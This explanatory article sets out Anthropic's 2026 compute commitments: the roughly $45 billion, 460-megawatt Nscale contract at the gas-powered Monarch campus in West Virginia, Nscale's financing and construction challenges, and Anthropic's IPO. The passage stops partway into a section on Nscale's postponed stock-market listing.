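# Anthropic's 2026 compute commitments, the Nscale deal and the IPO

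## How an AI company rents computing power

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops the Claude family of AI models and sells access to them to businesses and individuals. It runs the models mostly on other companies' computers. During 2026 it signed contracts to rent many more of those computers, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars over the coming years. One contract, for about $45 billion over six years, is with Nscale, a London company that plans to supply the machines from a campus in West Virginia. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Nobody yet knows whether all the rented capacity will arrive on time, or whether Anthropic will earn enough to pay for it.

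Anthropic rents what the industry calls "compute", the processing capacity that trains and runs AI models. Most of it is in data centers, large buildings full of computers with heavy-duty power and cooling. Compute is Anthropic's biggest operating expense. In its stock-market filing, the company told investors that its work depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

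### Why AI needs special chips

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers called parameters. To write a reply, a computer has to multiply and add using the whole list once for every token (a word or a piece of one). A common rule of thumb is two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token when the model is answering, and six when it is being trained, because training also requires calculating how to adjust each parameter.

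The totals get large quickly. Take an imaginary model with one trillion parameters and train it on 20 trillion tokens. That comes to 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. A single chip that gets through 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, which is roughly what a good recent one can do, would need about 3,800 years. A hundred thousand of them would need two weeks, if they lost no time waiting for one another. (Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, which cuts the bill, though not by enough to change the picture.)

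Ordinary processors handle varied instructions a few at a time, so they are poorly suited to AI work. AI chips do thousands of multiplications at once and have very fast memory right beside the arithmetic units. They also need fast connections to each other. A training run spreads one job over thousands of chips that constantly swap results, so the chips generally sit close together. Serving customers is easier to split between sites because each request is mostly separate and can go wherever there is room. Unlike a training run, this work has no end point, and it grows as customers are added.

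Anthropic uses four families of chips: Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), AMD's GPUs, the TPUs Google makes with Broadcom, and Amazon's Trainium. Programs tuned for one family usually need reworking for another. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent years building software that decides which jobs run on which chips at which cloud company. That work gives Anthropic more suppliers to choose from than a buyer tied to one kind of chip has, which is partly why it has contracts with so many.

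### Dollars and megawatts

News reports of a compute deal usually give its price in dollars and its size in megawatts, the electrical power that the equipment can draw. A thousand megawatts is a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Chip counts are a less stable measure of capacity than power, because a chip from 2027 will do several times the work of one from 2024, and the parties to a long contract may not know which chips the building will eventually hold. The power connection limits what anyone can install there, whatever the brand, and it is hard to get. Woolcock, an analyst quoted by CIO Dive, described frontier AI as moving "from a chip race to a systems-and-power race", won by the suppliers that can secure chips, networking and electricity together.

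Megawatts are a crude measure of computing capacity. A 100-megawatt site with new chips can do several times as much work as one with old chips. Some companies count only the power that reaches the computers (the "critical IT load"), while others count the whole site, including cooling, so two correct figures for the same site can differ.

22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, estimates that recent deals, including Nscale's, cost about $16 million per megawatt per year. This fits the press reports. Kobie (2026), in *Reports*, described the Nscale deal as 460 megawatts for six years, and at $45 billion that comes to $16.3 million per megawatt per year. 22V estimates that a building with power but no computers costs only about $2 million per megawatt per year. If this one firm's estimates are even roughly right, most of the money in a full-service contract pays for the chips and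 running them, rather than for the building.

### The layers of supply

Between the chip designer and the AI company there are usually at least two other businesses.

Chip makers design the processors. Nvidia and AMD sell theirs widely, while Google and Amazon originally developed TPUs and Trainium for their own data centers. The data center's owner finds a site, obtains permits, gets an electricity connection and constructs the building. A cloud operator fills it with chips, wires them together, keeps them running and rents them out. The AI company uses the computing power to build models it can sell.

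One company often covers several layers. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the "hyperscalers", own data centers and the chips inside them. They also run the cloud service. A "neocloud", such as Nscale or CoreWeave, is a newer and smaller company that specializes in renting out AI chips.

At other sites, different companies provide different layers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a study of how the companies behind one Anthropic project raised their money, describes this arrangement at a site called Lake Mariner. The developer TeraWulf is responsible for completing the buildings, which its project companies own. Fluidstack, a data center operator, rents the finished space from TeraWulf, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack for the space and for running it. Another company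 owns the project's TPUs and exists only to buy them and lease them to Anthropic.

Lenders help finance all of them. Someone has to pay for the concrete, the transformers and the chips before the first customer request comes in, and few of the companies involved have that much cash, so they borrow against signed contracts. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026), a trade newsletter's reading of the filing, compares Anthropic to a store chain that signs a lease for a mall nobody has built. The developer then uses the lease to get a construction loan from a bank.

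This only works if lenders believe the tenant will pay. Anthropic's revenue has grown very fast, but Epoch AI notes that fast growth is different from a long record of steady cash flow, and The Decoder's *Anthropic recruits ex-Google data center veterans to build its own AI infrastructure* notes that the company lacks a strong credit rating. So in some projects a bigger company promises to cover part of the lenders' losses if the payments stop. Google does this at Lake Mariner, and has its own reason to help because it gains when more TPUs go into use.

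### Three ways to buy

A cloud service is the simplest option. The supplier provides working machines, replaces the ones that break and deals with the electricity company, while the customer's engineers use the machines over the network. The customer pays the supplier's profit margin and depends on the supplier's priorities. That dependence is awkward for Anthropic because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all have AI products of their own. Forlini quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that these companies could "prioritize their own compute needs".

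An AI company can instead rent a dedicated data center. A partner secures the land and power, constructs the building and runs it, and the AI company is the only tenant, often for ten years or more. The AI company chooses the equipment but also has to find the chips. If they arrive late or it loses customers, it still pays rent on a building it isn't fully using.

An AI company can rent chips separately, through an equipment lease. As Epoch AI describes it, a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys racks (cabinets of connected chips) and leases them to the AI company for a fixed number of years. The lease payments repay the loan. If the payments stop, the lenders have a claim on the racks, although used AI chips may not fetch much by then. The AI company can use the hardware without paying the purchase price up front, but it needs somewhere to put it.

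Anthropic combines leased chips and dedicated buildings in a program called Anthropic Direct, whose first data center began operating in 2026. Global Data Center Hub quotes the company as describing its strategy as "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator [AI chip] investments". Given the prices above, this order makes sense, because buildings take a long time to construct and are comparatively cheap, while chips are expensive and improve every year.

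Anthropic expects "long-term economic advantages" from Anthropic Direct, according to Forlini. It may well get them, since the arrangement cuts out a cloud company's margin. But in return for that margin, the cloud company had to get the chips and building ready at the same time, and more of that job now falls to Anthropic.

### Commitments, backlogs and registration statements

A non-cancelable commitment is a sum that the buyer must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. For example, a company that reserves 100 megawatts and uses only 60 still pays for 100. Such contracts are often called "take-or-pay". Kahn reports that Anthropic owes much of its promised cloud spending regardless of how much its customers use Claude. Suppliers have reason to insist on these terms, because a contract that the buyer can cancel does little to help them borrow from a bank. The headline value of a deal can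 be larger than the non-cancelable part, because some announced sums are maximums and others include estimates of what the buyer will want years from now.

The supplier counts the same contract in its backlog, which is the value of signed contracts that it has not yet delivered or booked as revenue. *Nscale targets a US IPO on a $51bn contract backlog* (Dina, 2026) put Nscale's backlog at $51 billion in early August 2026. By mid-November, *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026) put its contracts at $103.4 billion, including the Anthropic deal. Anthropic also has a backlog, because some of its customers have signed up for future use of Claude. Kahn puts it at about $10.8 billion at the end of June, under its accounting name, "remaining performance obligations". A backlog can shrink if a customer fails or the supplier can't deliver.

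Most of what the public knows about Anthropic's contracts comes from its registration statement. A company files this document, called Form S-1, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before its initial public offering (IPO), when it first sells shares to the public. It covers the company's business, accounts and risks. Companies can first send the SEC a draft in private. Anthropic (2026) said that submitting its draft gave it "the option to go public after the SEC completes its review".

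The public version comes later and is still incomplete. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), for example, left the number of shares and the price blank. The company had added the share count and an estimated price range by the time of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), three weeks later. Nobody may buy the shares until the statement takes legal effect, as Anthropic (2026) had to state when it announced the filing. The SEC reviews the statement but does not vouch for its contents or judge whether the shares are worth buying. Companies face legal liability for false statements in an S-1, so it is better evidence than an anonymous source in a news story. However, an S-1 goes out of date quickly. Williams (2026), who read the whole filing, found in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that it covered the company's finances only through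 30 June.

### Why a signed contract may bring no chips for a year

Anthropic arranges its compute 12 to 18 months before it can use it, according to Global Data Center Hub. The Nscale deal fits this pattern, since news of it came out in late August 2026 and Kobie reported that the chips would be available from the end of 2027.

Much of the wait is for the data center to be built. Epoch AI says land needs a large power connection and related grid work, permits, electrical equipment, and a builder with available crews before it can become a data center site. Several of these depend on the timetables of utilities and public agencies. Anthropic has tried to save time by working with several developers at once, so that sites can be built in parallel.

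The chips can be late too. Buyers often sign for a generation that has barely started shipping, as Nscale's customers are doing with Nvidia's Vera Rubin. The racks also arrive in batches. In the TPU project that Epoch AI studied, deliveries stretch over more than a year, and technicians have to install, connect and test each batch before it can be used. Space in a data center that is already running is valuable because a contract for it can start much sooner.

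Rent commonly starts when the capacity is delivered. At Lake Mariner, Fluidstack begins to pay as each building is handed over. Until then, the tenant has a large obligation that does not yet appear in its running costs, and the developer has a loan but no income from the site. If delivery is late, the developer's interest keeps mounting and the tenant has customers it can't serve.

An AI company therefore has to estimate its needs more than a year ahead. According to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic has admitted that it underestimated how much compute it would need and that customers have consistently wanted more than it had. If it underestimates again, it will have to ration its service or turn business away, but if it overestimates, it will be paying for idle machines under contracts it can't cancel.

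### Timeline

- 1 June 2026: Anthropic announces that it has confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC.
- 26 August 2026: Bloomberg News reports the Nscale deal, and Reuters carries the news the same day in a short item by Babu (2026), in *Anthropic to pay Nscale $45 billion to rent AI computing power*.
- 26 October 2026: Anthropic files its registration statement publicly.
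- 19 November 2026: Anthropic's shares begin trading on Nasdaq under the ticker ANT, after an offering at $83 a share that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

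## What Anthropic agreed to rent from Nscale

Anthropic and Nscale signed four contracts on 25 August 2026. The contracts could bring Nscale up to about $44.6 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports Anthropic, Nscale Talks on Second Computing Deal* (2026), which took the figure from Nscale's stock-market filing. News reports usually round it to $45 billion. Anthropic will get about 460 megawatts of computing power for six years at Monarch, a campus in Mason County, West Virginia. Nscale still has to build the data center, and the first machines are due in late 2027.

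### The building and the machines

In March 2026, Nscale agreed to buy the company behind the Monarch site. Nscale (2026) described the property as up to 2,250 acres with a state-certified microgrid, a private power system that generates electricity on site. Deutscher (2026), in *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal*, reported that the campus will run entirely on this microgrid. Anthropic's capacity therefore depends on a new power plant as well as a new data center.

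News stories give several different sizes for Monarch, which makes the deal easy to misread. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale* that Anthropic's 460 megawatts are in the first of three planned buildings, which together come to about 1.35 gigawatts. A third of that is 450 megawatts, so Anthropic seems to be taking the whole first building. 李 reports in *AI数据中心“新贵”Nscale IPO* that the site's first two gigawatts will start up in 2028. That figure may count the power plant's output and not just what the computers draw. Nscale thinks the site could eventually support eight gigawatts or more, of which Anthropic's contract covers about 6%.

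The chips will be from Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation, which pairs a general-purpose processor (Vera) with a GPU (Rubin). Nvidia sells them in racks of 72 GPUs, connected so that they work almost as one machine.

News reports of the deal don't give the number of chips, but it can be roughly estimated. Deutscher counted 461,000 GPUs that Nscale has running or under contract. EconoTimes' *Nscale Filing Puts $103.4 Billion in Active and Contracted TCV* (2026) put the matching capacity at 1.37 gigawatts, or about three kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the other equipment. At that rate, 460 megawatts would run around 155,000 GPUs, or a little over 2,000 racks. The real number could well be a fifth higher or lower, because the average mixes chip generations that draw different amounts of power.

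### What the press reported and what the companies confirmed

Almost everything the public knew about the deal in August came from unnamed sources. Bloomberg reported the price, the six-year term, the 460-megawatt capacity, the type of chip and the building. CNBC's sources gave a similar account. When Kobie asked the companies, Nscale's spokesperson said they could not confirm details from the reports, and Anthropic had not replied when her article came out.

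The best early confirmation came from Aker, a Norwegian holding company with a large stake in Nscale, which disclosed a roughly $45 billion Nscale contract in a regulatory announcement. Aker did not name the customer, so Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale’s $45bn AI compute contract* treated the contract as certain but Anthropic's part in it as probable.

Nscale filed to list its shares in New York on 18 September. The filing named Anthropic and valued the deal at $44.6 billion. Anthropic's registration statement, filed on 26 October, described extensive commitments to Nscale, according to *Anthropic letter på sløret om Nscale-avtale* (Resvoll, 2026). Nscale amended its filing on 12 November. The value of the Anthropic deal had not changed, and Anthropic was now Nscale's biggest customer, according to *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (Dina, 2026).

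The August reports were largely accurate on price and size but left out the conditions. In early September, The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO* noted that Nscale had still not disclosed how much of its contract value depended on finishing construction or making capacity available. The filing showed that most, and perhaps all, of the Anthropic contracts' value depended on these conditions.

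### When Anthropic pays and when the deal can end

The figure of about $44.6 billion is a maximum, because Nscale expects to collect the money only as it delivers capacity and keeps it available. EconoTimes reported that under one of the four agreements, Anthropic must also accept each block of computing power before that block's service term begins. In contracts like this, acceptance usually means the customer tests the machines and agrees that they work as promised.

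If Nscale is late, Anthropic shouldn't have to pay for the months of delay, at least under that agreement. The terms also mean the payments probably won't be a flat $7.4 billion a year. The real delivery schedule isn't public. As a hypothetical example, the 460 megawatts might arrive in four equal blocks, three months apart, starting in December 2027, each with its own six-year term. Anthropic would then start by paying at a rate of about $1.9 billion a year and reach the full rate in September 2028. It would pay about $4.6 billion in the first twelve months, and the last block would run until September 2034.

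The Anthropic agreements could also be terminated if Nscale fails to meet specific milestones or strict standards for keeping the computing power available, according to 李, whose article draws on Bloomberg's reading of the filing. Reports of the filing don't include the milestone dates or the length of any grace period. The contract is worth much less to Nscale if Anthropic can leave after a month's delay than if Nscale has a year to catch up.

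Anthropic has less freedom once the machines are running. Nscale describes its contracts as fixed-price and take-or-pay, meaning customers pay for the capacity whether or not they use it. If the Anthropic agreements follow that pattern, Nscale bears most of the risk until delivery, and Anthropic bears the risk of weak demand afterwards.

Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is much easier to end. Willison (2026) quoted SpaceX's registration statement, under which either company can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice. Reports of the Nscale filing mention no similar term, and one would be surprising because Nscale needs a contract it can borrow against.

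The reports also don't mention a prepayment. A large deposit would have helped Nscale, which in September had no binding commitments for the financing it expected to need for the Anthropic contracts. One of the other three agreements may still include a deposit that reporters missed.

The start date is the least certain of the main terms. Press sources put it in late 2027, which is when Nscale (2026) had already promised the first capacity in March, when it announced its earlier plans for the site with Microsoft. The date stayed the same when the customer changed over the summer. Nscale may have kept working on the site and lost no time, but the date can't be assumed to be a new estimate that Anthropic and Nscale worked out together in August.

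### What $16 million per megawatt buys

Spread evenly over six years, $44.6 billion is $7.43 billion a year, or about $20 million a day. For 460 megawatts, that is $16.2 million per megawatt per year. (The earlier figure of $16.3 million used the rounded total of $45 billion.) If the estimate of 155,000 GPUs is about right, Anthropic will pay around $48,000 a year for each GPU, or about $5.50 an hour.

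This is the price of a full cloud service, chips and building included, and Nscale should still own the hardware at the end.

It's less clear whether the rent includes electricity, since news reports don't break the price down, but it makes little difference. Drawing 460 megawatts continuously for a year uses about four million megawatt-hours. At $100 per megawatt-hour, a high price for a large industrial customer in the US, the bill would be about $400 million, or 5% of the rent.

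This price is hard to compare with those of other deals because most announcements leave out the price, the capacity or the number of years. For example, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity at two sites, Colossus and Colossus II. Kobie described a SpaceX deal for up to 300 megawatts, but that may be only part of the capacity the payment covers. If so, the $50 million per megawatt per year that these figures imply, three times Nscale's price, is too high.

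Nscale's other contracts make a better comparison. Sacra, a research firm that profiles private companies, values Nscale's contract with Microsoft for a 240-megawatt site in Texas at up to $14 billion. Subtracting the Anthropic deal from Nscale's contract totals at the end of August also gives an average for the remaining contracts.

| Contract | Value | Capacity | Value per megawatt, whole contract | Length |
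| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic at Monarch | up to $44.6 billion | about 460 MW | $97 million | six years |
| Microsoft in Texas | up to $14 billion | 240 MW | $58 million | unknown |
| All Nscale contracts except Anthropic's | $58.8 billion | about 910 MW | $65 million | varies |

Anthropic is paying much more per megawatt in total, but part of the gap may be because its contract is longer. At Anthropic's yearly rate, $58 million would pay for a megawatt for about three and a half years, and $65 million would pay for four. If Microsoft's Texas contract is about that short, the two companies are paying the same yearly rate, but if it runs for five or six years, Microsoft is paying less. The longer term seems a bit more likely, because Nscale's contracts with Microsoft, signed since late 2025, extend as far as 2033.

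A higher price wouldn't prove that Anthropic bargained badly. Vera Rubin chips cost more than older ones and should do more work per megawatt. The 240 megawatts in Texas could also be the figure for the whole site, which would make Microsoft's true price higher than it looks.

### Microsoft's withdrawal

Microsoft wanted Monarch before Anthropic did. On 17 March 2026, Nscale announced that it was buying the site and that it had a letter of intent from Microsoft for up to 1.35 gigawatts of Vera Rubin computing power there, covering all three buildings. A letter of intent sets out a deal that two companies hope to make. It normally leaves both free to drop the deal, and Microsoft did so during the summer.

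Little has been reported about why Microsoft and Google passed on the capacity. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site citing the news outlet Semafor, says that Microsoft pulled out after reviewing its data center portfolio, and that Google also had a chance to take the capacity that later went to Anthropic but declined after reviewing its capital spending plans. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing*, also reported that both companies passed.

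One could take this as a warning about the site. Microsoft and Google know as much about data centers as anyone and have far more money than Anthropic, yet neither wanted this one. A "portfolio review" is also the kind of reason a company gives when it doesn't want to explain its decision.

But Microsoft doesn't seem to have lost confidence in Nscale itself. Its remaining contracts with the company are worth about $43.8 billion, nearly as much as Anthropic's, and it took over an Nscale project in Norway after OpenAI pulled out in April. Hyperscalers, unlike Anthropic, can also wait for a better site or build one themselves. Anthropic had been short of compute all year, so it could reasonably accept a site that a better-supplied company would skip. The available evidence doesn't show which of these explanations matters more.

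Nscale had lost a possible customer for the whole campus and gained a signed one for a third of it. Only the signed contract counted in the figures it showed investors. The backlog that Dina reported in early August had roughly doubled by the end of the month, and Anthropic accounts for about 85% of the increase. Two buildings, or roughly 900 megawatts, still had no announced tenant.

### Talks about a second building

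On 19 October Bloomberg reported that Anthropic and Nscale were discussing another deal. Reuters got the details from one person familiar with the matter, in a story excerpted in Slashdot's *Nscale, Anthropic In Talks For New $45 Billion AI Cloud Deal* (2026). Anthropic would rent a second building at Monarch with 460 megawatts of Vera Rubin chips for about $45 billion, the same capacity and approximate price as in the first deal. Anthropic declined to comment.

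Holloway (2026) explained in *Nscale, Anthropic Talks Point to Second $45bn Compute Deal* that the new contract would come on top of the existing $44.6 billion, though its numbers are very similar to August's. Anthropic would then have about 920 megawatts at Monarch, roughly two thirds of the three-building campus, at a total cost of about $90 billion. If the second contract also runs for six years, the price per megawatt would be almost the same.

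The two companies had not signed by mid-November, as far as Nscale's filings show. A second contract of this size would have taken Nscale's total to nearly $150 billion. In the amended filing of 12 November, the total was $105.8 billion, only $2.4 billion more than at the end of August. ServerNews' *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей* (2026), a Russian report on Nscale's latest prospectus, still gave 1.37 gigawatts of active and contracted capacity, apparently without another 460 megawatts.

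Neither company had announced a second deal by early December. They could have signed one quietly after 12 November, but a company preparing to sell shares would normally have to tell investors about a contract that large. In the month before news of the talks, shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, two rival neoclouds, had fallen by more than a quarter as investors worried about how much such companies were borrowing. A second building would add to what Nscale has to raise, and in September it did not yet have the money for the first.

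## How Nscale has to finance and build the site

Nscale has to spend tens of billions of dollars at Monarch before most of Anthropic's money arrives. The developer of a project like this usually signs a customer, borrows against the contract, and orders the chips while crews put up the buildings and the power supply. The customer then tests the machines and starts paying rent. By early December 2026 Nscale had signed Anthropic and started work on the site, but it had not announced the loans.

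Nscale is small for a project of this size. It had $140.6 million in revenue and lost $1.02 billion in the first half of 2026, as Rijo reported from its registration statement. Running the service cost $189.6 million, more than its revenue, even before depreciation. Nscale had about 55 megawatts running, and Anthropic's building alone is meant to hold more than eight times that.

The amended filing of 12 November, reported by Dina, gives preliminary figures of $307.5 million in revenue and a $1.69 billion loss for the first nine months. Third-quarter revenue was therefore about $167 million, more than in the whole first half, and the third-quarter loss was roughly $670 million.

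### What the $103 billion counts

Nscale's backlog of signed contracts was $103.4 billion at the end of August. The company counts a contract's full value as soon as both sides have signed, even if construction has not started, because the customer is then committed to paying for whatever Nscale delivers. Anthropic's $44.6 billion contract therefore entered the backlog in a single day in August, but Nscale can book the revenue only as it provides the service, over six years or more.

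Nscale also reports how much of the total belongs to "active" contracts. In mid-November this was about $6.4 billion out of $105.8 billion, or 6%, according to Dina, up from $0.5 billion out of $38.0 billion at the end of 2025. Nscale has brought some capacity into service this year, but it has signed new contracts about eleven times as fast.

When a customer pays part of the price in advance, the supplier can fund construction between signing and the start of service without paying interest to a bank. *What the Price Believes* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter's valuation of Nscale based on its filing, counts $19.2 billion of customer cash still to come. The contracts are worth more than five times that, so the figure presumably includes only payments due before the service they cover.

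If so, it is a lot of money for a company with $5.5 billion of debt. But a customer that pays $1 billion early owes $1 billion less later, when Nscale will need the rent to repay its lenders. Customers also tend to link early payments to progress at a particular site. Since no report describes a deposit from Anthropic, most of this cash probably comes from Microsoft's contracts for other sites, and it may do little to fund the West Virginia site.

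### Borrowing $30 billion

Dina reports that Nscale needs to raise at least $30 billion more for Anthropic's data center. That is about twice the $14.6 billion at which investors valued the whole company in March. Its total debt has already risen from $137.4 million at the end of June to $5.5 billion at the end of September.

Lenders to a project like this want the owner to put in some money that absorbs the first losses. If they asked for 20%, Nscale would have to find $6 billion itself and could borrow the other $24 billion.

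In theory, Nscale could just about do this. In September it arranged more than $3 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Deutscher, citing Bloomberg's sources, said Nscale hoped to raise up to $3 billion from its stock-market listing. However, the same cash can't also pay for the 11 other data center projects Nscale is working on. One in Ward County, Texas, will cost $1.85 billion, and work on a site in North Carolina will cost $1.2 billion.

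Anthropic can end the contract if Nscale misses deadlines or fails to get the financing, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网's *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026). This creates a circular problem, because the lenders need a firm contract before they lend, but the contract isn't quite firm until Nscale has the loans. Companies usually get around this by having everyone sign on the same day and releasing the loans in stages. Even then, if one large lender pulled out late, Nscale could also lose Anthropic as a customer.

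Lenders will also look at Anthropic's finances, because it has to keep paying until 2033 or later. Its own share sale raised $81.3 billion in November, which should make them more comfortable than they would have been in August. But news reports don't mention a larger company backing Anthropic's rent at Monarch, as Google does at Lake Mariner.

### Whether the rent covers the cost

The full 1.35-gigawatt campus and its power plant would cost about $71 billion, including $47 billion for chips, according to planning documents reported by Stanciuc. Anthropic's 460 megawatts are 34% of the campus, so a proportional share of the cost is about $24 billion, with $16 billion for chips and $8 billion for the building and power supply. Using the earlier estimate of 155,000 GPUs, the chips would cost around $100,000 each, including racks and networking.

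Anthropic's rent of up to $44.6 billion would leave Nscale with up to $20 billion, out of which it would still have to pay running costs and interest.

Nscale's figures for investors allow a rough estimate of its running costs. TechFeed relayed an illustration in which all the company's contracts are in service and bring in $18.1 billion a year, with an adjusted profit of $13.6 billion. Adjusted profit usually leaves out interest and the cost of equipment wearing out, so the $4.5 billion difference should be mostly staff, fuel, repairs and rent. Across Nscale's 1.37 gigawatts, that is $3.3 million per megawatt per year, or about $1.5 billion a year for Anthropic's share.

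The table below assumes Nscale borrows the entire cost at 8% and repays it in six equal yearly installments. The second column uses the proportional share, and the third uses the $30 billion Nscale needs to raise.

| Per year, at full capacity | Build costs $24 billion | Build costs $30 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rent from Anthropic | $7.4 billion | $7.4 billion |
| Running costs | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
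| Left for lenders | $5.9 billion | $5.9 billion |
| Loan payment | $5.2 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Surplus or shortfall | +$0.7 billion | −$0.6 billion |

The contract pays for the site if it costs $24 billion, though barely at 10% interest, and falls a little short if it costs $30 billion. It therefore matters why the two figures differ. The first building may have to carry the cost of pipelines, roads and generators that later buildings will share. The $30 billion could also include interest during construction and a cash reserve, or chip prices may have risen since the planning documents were prepared.

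The estimate also depends on how the companies count megawatts. If Anthropic's 460 megawatts included power for cooling and the campus figure didn't, Anthropic's share of the cost would be less than $24 billion. This mismatch seems unlikely, since three 460-megawatt buildings add up to roughly the campus total.

Nscale's actual loans will probably have easier terms than the ones in the table. Buildings and generators last for decades, so lenders may give Nscale much longer than six years to repay what it borrows for them. Nscale's payments would then be lower during Anthropic's contract, but it would still owe money on the site when the contract ended. It would need Anthropic to renew, or another tenant that would accept six-year-old chips or pay for new ones.

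### Ordering the chips

Most of the money for the machines will go to Nvidia, which has unusually close ties with Nscale. Nvidia already owns shares in Nscale. After the listing, it will be the only holder of a class of non-voting shares, according to Rijo. It also committed $2 billion of September's convertible financing, double the amount in Nscale's first filing.

None of this guarantees Nscale its chips. Dina quotes Nscale's warning that Nvidia doesn't have to "give us priority allocation, favorable pricing or early access to new products". If Vera Rubin chips are scarce in 2027, Nscale will compete for them with hyperscalers that can pay cash.

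Nscale could be unable to pay for its chips if it commits to large orders before it has the loans, but if it waits for the loans, the chips may come too late for Anthropic's deadlines.

Nvidia's $2 billion investment is probably some evidence that a well-informed investor trusts the project, but it is weaker evidence than the same amount from a pension fund would be. Much of what Nscale raises will come back to Nvidia as chip sales, so Nvidia could have good reason to invest even if it thought the shares were a poor bet.

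### Buildings and a private power plant

In September, work at Monarch was moving from site preparation to constructing the buildings, and hiring was still under way (Jenkins, 2026, *Monarch Compute Campus to go vertical soon*). The first machines were due about 15 months later.

The campus's private power plant will run mainly on natural gas, as was planned before Nscale owned the site. Two energy investors, Fidelis New Energy and 8090 Industries, set up a company called American Intelligence & Power Corporation to develop it, and sold that company to Nscale in March. Marcellus Drilling News' *Mason County, WV Data Center* (2026), an article in a gas-industry newsletter, describes three buildings and 984 gas and diesel engines.

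The first phase totals 2.16 gigawatts of generation, 1.6 times the computing capacity of the three buildings. A site with no grid connection needs a large margin like this because it can't buy power when engines break down or need servicing. At the same ratio, Anthropic's building would need about 740 megawatts of generation.

With hundreds of small engines instead of a few big turbines, losing one engine hardly matters. Crews can also install the engines in batches, so the first computers could start up well before the whole plant is finished. But Nscale has to get all of those engines delivered, then connect and maintain them.

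The plant also needs permits and gas. The owners applied for a construction permit on 20 April 2026. In June, Marcellus Drilling News' *WV DEP Reviews Gas Pipe Permits for Data Center in Mason County* (2026) reported that West Virginia's environmental regulator was reviewing permits for the pipelines that will bring gas to the site. A pipeline delay would be as bad for Anthropic as a delay to the building.

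Nscale's trouble in England shows why a developer might accept this extra work. In October Microsoft canceled its contract for a planned Nscale data center in Loughton, near London, after officials said the grid couldn't supply enough power until the 2030s. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* that Nscale had planned to install 23,040 Nvidia GPUs there by early 2027, using 50 megawatts at first. Monarch's first building needs about nine times as much power, and waiting for a utility to supply it could have taken years.

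Burning gas on this scale also pollutes the local area. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, says Monarch could become one of the country's biggest data center polluters. Meadows (2026), in *West Virginia Deserves the Full Story on Data Centers*, a commentary for a West Virginia news network, says this claim is simple and omits the project's possible benefits and other variables. Those benefits may well be real, but they don't make the claim wrong. Gas engines release very roughly half a ton of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so running Anthropic's computers around the clock would produce about two million tons a year, not counting cooling.

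Nscale has promised its neighbors that it will pay for its own power supply and won't use drinking water to cool the machines, according to Sævold (2026), in *Nscale bygger gigantdatasenter i USA med eget gasskraftverk for 640 mrd*. Local opponents could still affect the schedule by challenging the permits in court.

### From finished building to first rent

A data center can be built, powered and equipped with chips and still earn nothing. Another Nscale site, in Norway, has reportedly had cooling leaks, a fire and problems with regulators, according to Wheatley. Similar problems would be expensive at Monarch because Anthropic doesn't have to accept machines that fail its tests.

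By then the loans will be accruing interest. Interest on $30 billion at 8% is $200 million a month, and the rent on a full building is about $620 million a month. If the whole building were finished but sat idle for three months, Nscale would owe $600 million in interest, nearly twice its revenue for the first nine months of 2026, and have no rent to pay it with.

### What the sceptics doubt

Much of the doubt about Nscale stems from how little it has built. The Information's *How Nscale’s Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch* calls the company puny and relatively new, despite its fast growth and large backlog. Cape Fear Advisors makes a similar argument, estimating that Nscale is worth about $16 billion if it delivers its existing contracts. Anyone who pays more is also betting that Nscale will fill Monarch and that the financing will follow.

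Nscale's own forecasts support the sceptics. In March, The Information reported on documents that Goldman Sachs had prepared for Nscale's fundraising, which forecast revenue of $1.5 billion in 2026 and $30 billion in 2027. To reach the 2026 figure, Nscale would need about $1.2 billion in the last three months of the year, seven times what it made in the previous three. The 2027 figure looks even less plausible, because it is far more than the $18.1 billion a year that Nscale later said all its contracts could bring in once they were running. However, Nscale still hoped in March to rent the whole of Monarch to Microsoft, and a forecast that included that deal was bound to be too high.

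Nscale's public response has mostly been about Microsoft. After the Loughton cancellation, a spokesperson told The Telegraph that the relationship was "strong and long-term" and that the grid problem didn't affect the two companies' other contracts. Nscale also said it was still committed to Loughton and was looking for other sources of power there. Wheatley adds that Nscale's sites for Microsoft in Texas and Portugal, and a second one in Norway, still seemed to be on track.

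This is a fair answer to the claim that Nscale is losing its customers, but it doesn't address the $30 billion. On that question, the best point in Nscale's favor is the six-year contract. If Nscale announced a large loan for Monarch, that would do more to resolve the question than any forecast.

### The postponed listing

Nscale had hoped to be a public company by now. In September it filed to list on the New York Stock Exchange under the ticker NSCL, but the filing did not yet give a share price or the number of shares.

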